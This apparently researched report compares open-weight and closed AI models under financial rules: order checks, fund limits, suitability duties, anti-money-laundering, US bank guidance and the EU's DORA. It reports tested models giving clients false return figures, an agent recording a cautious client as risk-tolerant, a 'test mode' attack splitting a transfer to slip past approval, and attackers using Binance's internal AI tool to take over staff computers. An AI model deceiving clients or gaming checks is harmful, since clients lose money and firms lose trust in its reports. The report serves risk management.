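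All sides have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that companies such as Replit can use them to cut costs. Anthropic, which did not sign, competes with the developers of those models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance also urged lawmakers in December to preserve access, citing lower costs across many industries. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* goes further by proposing a legal safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours generally protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, so the protection for victims would depend on how strict those conditions were.

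Any American rule that requires permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since no person writes them and nobody can read an idea from them directly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a court. Similar limits on a licence for weights would make it difficult for regulators to delay a release for long, even if they had good reason to fear the model.

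The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so a law that punishes people for using a model to deceive investors avoids most of this constitutional problem, whether the model is open or closed. But such a law cannot prevent those people from getting the weights.

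## What do financial rules require of firms that use either kind of model?

Financial rules require banks, brokers and fund managers to check orders, advice and payments as they happen, whereas laws against fraud mostly take effect after someone has committed it. The duty to check falls on the firm, whichever model it uses. A broker whose agent floods the market with mistaken orders is in the same legal position whether the agent runs on Claude or on GLM. Under an EU regulation on investment firms, using an electronic system to give advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility for judging whether an investment suits the client.

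### What four rules would catch and miss

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order exceeds a credit or capital limit, has a price or size far outside the normal range, or looks like an accidental duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's AI agent cannot switch them off.

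Suppose an agent means to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each but orders 100,000. A limit of 10,000 shares per order would stop the $5 million purchase. The same check would probably miss an agent that places and cancels orders to create a false impression of demand, because each order is of ordinary size. The broker would have to find that pattern through later surveillance. The rule also doesn't require the broker to enforce a limit that a client has agreed with an outside adviser.

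Concentration limits for investment funds apply to the whole portfolio. Under Article 52 of the EU's UCITS directive, which covers funds sold to the public, a fund can normally invest up to 5 percent of its assets in the securities of one issuer. Countries may raise this limit to 10 percent, but holdings that each exceed 5 percent must then total no more than 40 percent of the fund.

The 40 percent limit is easy for an agent to miss. A €100 million fund might hold €9 million in each of four companies, or 36 percent in total. If an agent raises a fifth holding from €4 million to €6 million, the five together make 42 percent, but a check on single holdings would pass the trade because each is still below 10 percent. The rule also allows an agent to put 4 percent into each of ten chipmakers, whose shares may all fall together. Ling and colleagues cite this directive as one basis for their position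 limit, but their example cap of 20 percent is much looser than the usual limit on shares in one company, so passing their test is no evidence that an agent could run such a fund.

The EU's client-protection duties, in Articles 24 and 25 of MiFID II, depend more on judgement. A firm must act in the client's best interests and give information that is fair, clear and not misleading. Before it recommends an investment, it must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for losses, and it must recommend only what suits the answers.

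A firm can automate part of this. If a pensioner needs the money in two years, software can block recommendations of any product on a high-risk list. But the block relies on the client's file, and an agent that asks leading questions can record a cautious client as willing to take risks, which makes a risky sale look suitable on paper. Software would also have trouble catching a false claim about returns made in conversation, unless it compared every figure with the product's records.

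Anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to identify its customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. In the United States, a bank must generally report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it if the transaction, or a group of related transactions, totals $5,000 or more. In the EU, these duties come from national laws based on a 2015 directive, and a single regulation will replace most of those laws on July 10, 2027.

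These checks could catch the "test mode" attack in FinVault, in which the agent split a large transfer into ten payments. A monitoring system that adds up a customer's transfers would detect the full amount even though the agent had approved each part. The system could easily miss a scam victim who sends savings to a new recipient, since the customer is genuine and may give a plausible reason. A report to the authorities also doesn't stop the payment by itself.

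Ordinary software between an agent and the market can check order sizes and fund limits with simple arithmetic, so if a model often tries to exceed a limit, most of those orders will be rejected. No similar check reliably stops a model from giving a client a misleading answer, and all eight models that Ling and colleagues tested often gave clients false figures for returns without being asked to. A bank with good order checks should therefore give more weight to a model's results on deception than to its results on position limits.

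### US guidance leaves a gap for agents

According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, US banks have largely managed AI under two frameworks. Model risk management covers how a bank tests and monitors the models behind its decisions, and third-party risk management covers its outside suppliers. Both were being revised in 2026, and neither fits a self-hosted agent well.

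On April 17, 2026, the three main banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes three parts of validation: examining a model's design, comparing its output with what later happened, and monitoring it for deterioration. Under the guidance, experts independent enough to object should be able to challenge the model and get it changed.

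A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the loan file and decides which tools to call. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed the exclusion in May and said she expected other risk-management practices to cover such systems.

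Those other practices include the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers. The agencies proposed a replacement on September 11, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still applied in early December.

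Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, tells banks to put the models they build or tune under the model-risk framework and the models they rent under the supplier framework. A closed API clearly falls under the supplier framework. A bank that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it as an agent has no rental contract, and the model-risk guidance excludes the system it has built. The 2023 guidance defines a supplier relationship broadly, as a business arrangement "by contract or otherwise", but a bank can hardly negotiate with a developer that doesn't know it is a user. The bank must still operate safely and obey the law, but it has less official advice on how to do so.

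The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, following a recent executive order. OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what would happen if an agent failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

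The OCC's supervisory framework creates no duties for banks, but they can use it to anticipate what examiners may ask, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may, for example, record who can start an agent, what data and systems the agent can reach, and when a person must review its work. The bank may also change how often it validates a model that the supplier keeps updating.

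### What the EU requires for outside technology

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets binding rules on suppliers. It has applied since January 17, 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, licensed crypto companies and most other financial firms. A firm remains fully responsible for a service it buys and must keep a register of its technology contracts. Each contract must name the countries where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing those countries.

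If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must report developments that could seriously affect the service, and the firm needs an exit plan with a transition period long enough to move elsewhere. These requirements would probably apply to an agent that approves payments but not to one that summarises news.

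European regulators can also supervise the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that specialises in AI models. A bank that buys Claude through one of these clouds therefore buys from a supplier under direct EU oversight, but that oversight does not cover how Anthropic trains the model.

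DORA's contract rules apply to services, and a set of downloaded weights is probably not a service, because nobody provides it on a continuing basis. The rules do cover the bank's contract if it rents servers to run the weights or buys access to the model from a host. In every case, DORA requires the bank to manage its own systems, including tracking them, testing them and controlling changes. Self-hosting therefore moves much of the work from the contract to the bank's own staff.

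### A closed API or open weights on the bank's own servers?

| Question | Closed model through an API | Open weights run by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The bank can test the service but cannot examine the weights | The bank can examine the weights and rerun the same version, usually without seeing the training data |
| Notice of changes | The developer can change the service, and the contract determines how much warning the bank gets | The model changes only when the bank changes it, but nobody has to tell the bank about a newly found flaw |
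| Audit | The bank needs audit rights over the developer and perhaps its cloud partner | The bank can audit everything it runs, but not the developer's training process |
| Data location | The contract sets the countries where the supplier may process data | The bank chooses, within the limits of any cloud service it rents |
| Continuity | The developer or a government can cut off access | The bank keeps its copy but needs hardware and staff to run it |
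| Safeguards | The developer maintains its classifiers, and the bank adds its own controls | The bank has to choose, install and update everything outside the model |

Open weights make validation easier to repeat, but it can still be incomplete. The Federal Reserve's guidance on traditional models advises banks to understand a supplier's "development data" as well as the model's design and performance. If that standard were applied to agents, banks would find it hard to meet with either kind of model, so they may have to rely mainly on their own tests.

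The same guidance advises banks to document and justify any changes they make to a purchased model, and to include those changes in the validation. This matters especially for open-weight models. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a bank should repeat the safety tests on the version it has trained.

For continuity, the bank has to compare the warning it will get with the time it needs to approve a replacement:

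time without an approved agent = time to validate a replacement − notice of withdrawal

If validating a replacement model takes six weeks and the contract guarantees two weeks' notice of withdrawal, the bank has no validated model for four weeks. When Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June, customers got no useful notice. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance for traditional models, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is finished if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. It is safer to validate a second model in advance, ideally an open-weight one that nobody can withdraw.

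Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. If a host closes or raises its prices, the bank can move the same weights to another host, whereas leaving a closed model's developer means changing models. The bank would still have to repeat its tests at the new host.

The closed service has its clearest advantage in safeguards. Anthropic can update a classifier for all its customers after seeing an attack on one of them. A bank that runs its own model sees only attacks on itself and needs people who can respond. But the bank can design its safeguards around its own work, without a developer's biology or cybersecurity filter interrupting an analyst.

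A firm owes its clients the same duties whether it uses an open-weight or a closed model. A large bank with a capable technical team and very sensitive client data has good reasons to host an open-weight model. A small adviser with outsourced IT support would probably be safer with a closed service, as long as its agent has narrow permissions and the firm can work without it for a few weeks.

### What regulators have said about agents

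Regulators in several countries have started to address agents directly. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in a December 2025 report that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take many steps that are hard to trace later. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines covering agents that would have firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and match controls to the risk. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

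Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is a common safeguard, but some officials doubt that it is enough. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put more emphasis on overall accountability. Their doubts are reasonable, because a reviewer may not have time to check each action. If an agent proposes 600 payments in an eight-hour day, one reviewer has 48 seconds for each, which is too little to read a contract or call a client. The reviewer may approve almost everything, and the firm could then hold that person responsible for payments that nobody could have checked properly in that time.

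Supervisors are also asking banks more questions. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June, US examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October, US and European regulators were looking at agents and at banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions.

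None of these statements appears to set separate requirements for open-weight and closed models. They classify AI mainly by its possible consequences, its autonomy and the firm's dependence on suppliers. The OCC framework comes closest to making the distinction. According to Morrison Foerster, where a system comes from is one of the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use.

This neutral approach makes sense for conduct, since bad advice causes a client the same loss whichever kind of model produced it. It works less well for resilience. If 50 banks rely on one closed model, a single order or outage can stop all their agents. If they all run copies of one open-weight model, nobody can switch them all off, but a flaw in the weights affects all 50 and each bank has to fix its own copy. An examiner could ask who outside the bank can change or withdraw the model, and who inside it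 would repair a flaw.

### How attackers used Binance's own AI tool

A deployer's controls must cover both the model's own mistakes and people who take over an agent or tool. According to *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026), hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. One of the exchange's internal AI tools helped the hackers move from one employee's computer to two others.

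Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out Binance's account of the attack:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallet systems clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a false copy of a common programming tool. Binance replaced the computer and the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned what the engineer and colleagues did.
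2. In September, the attackers invited a second engineer to interviews for an invented job. The engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer, and it installed malware that the security software did not recognise.
3. On October 20, the attackers used that computer to reach the internal AI tool, and through the tool they took over the computers of the first engineer and a third one.
4. The first engineer's computer held a token, a digital key that allowed its holder to install software on the exchange's systems.
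5. On October 29, the attackers used the stolen credentials to install and run a malicious program. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, Binance's wallets sent them the money.

Binance's account does not name the model, but the attack would probably have worked with either kind. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so their requests appeared to come from someone allowed to use the tool. A model trained to refuse theft might have detected an openly malicious request, but not that someone else was at the keyboard.

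Several ordinary controls could have made the attack harder. The exchange could have limited which computers the AI tool could reach and required fresh approval before the tool changed anything on them. It could also have kept powerful tokens off staff computers or made the tokens expire within hours. Similarly, Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC framework, a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker can exploit.

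The speed of the theft also shows why some limits must apply before a payment is made. The attackers had access through the AI tool for nine days, but the transfers took only about four minutes, at more than $1.5 billion a minute. Nobody could have investigated an alert in that time. A cap of $100 million an hour on automatic transfers could have kept the loss near that amount, but only if it ran on a system that the stolen token could not change. The market access rule similarly keeps order checks under the broker's control.

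Afterwards, Binance rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls, and retired the engineers' credentials. It also strengthened the wallets' risk controls and its detection of unusual behaviour. Replacing the model inside the tool would not have fixed any of the weaknesses the attackers used.

### Where these rules stop

All these duties depend on the firm having something to lose, such as a licence. A gang that runs an investment scam on its own hardware doesn't validate its model or answer an examiner's questions. Financial rules affect it only when its agent or its victims deal with a regulated firm, for example to open an account, send a payment, place an order or exchange cryptocurrency. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's plans may need to cover outside agents that use the bank's channels.

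Suppose 200 victims, spread across 40 banks, each send the gang $4,000. Each sending bank sees an average of five payments, which look like ordinary transfers. The receiving bank sees $800,000 arrive from 200 strangers and has a much better chance of noticing. If the gang spreads the money over 50 accounts, each account gets only four payments, but the gang has to pass 50 identity checks or recruit 50 people who already have accounts.

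Since October 2024, UK rules have given receiving banks a reason to look for scam payments. When a customer is tricked into sending money, the sending and receiving firms generally have to refund up to £85,000 and split the cost equally. They owe the refund whether the scammer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. The scheme covers only payments within the UK, so a gang can avoid it by persuading victims to send their money abroad.
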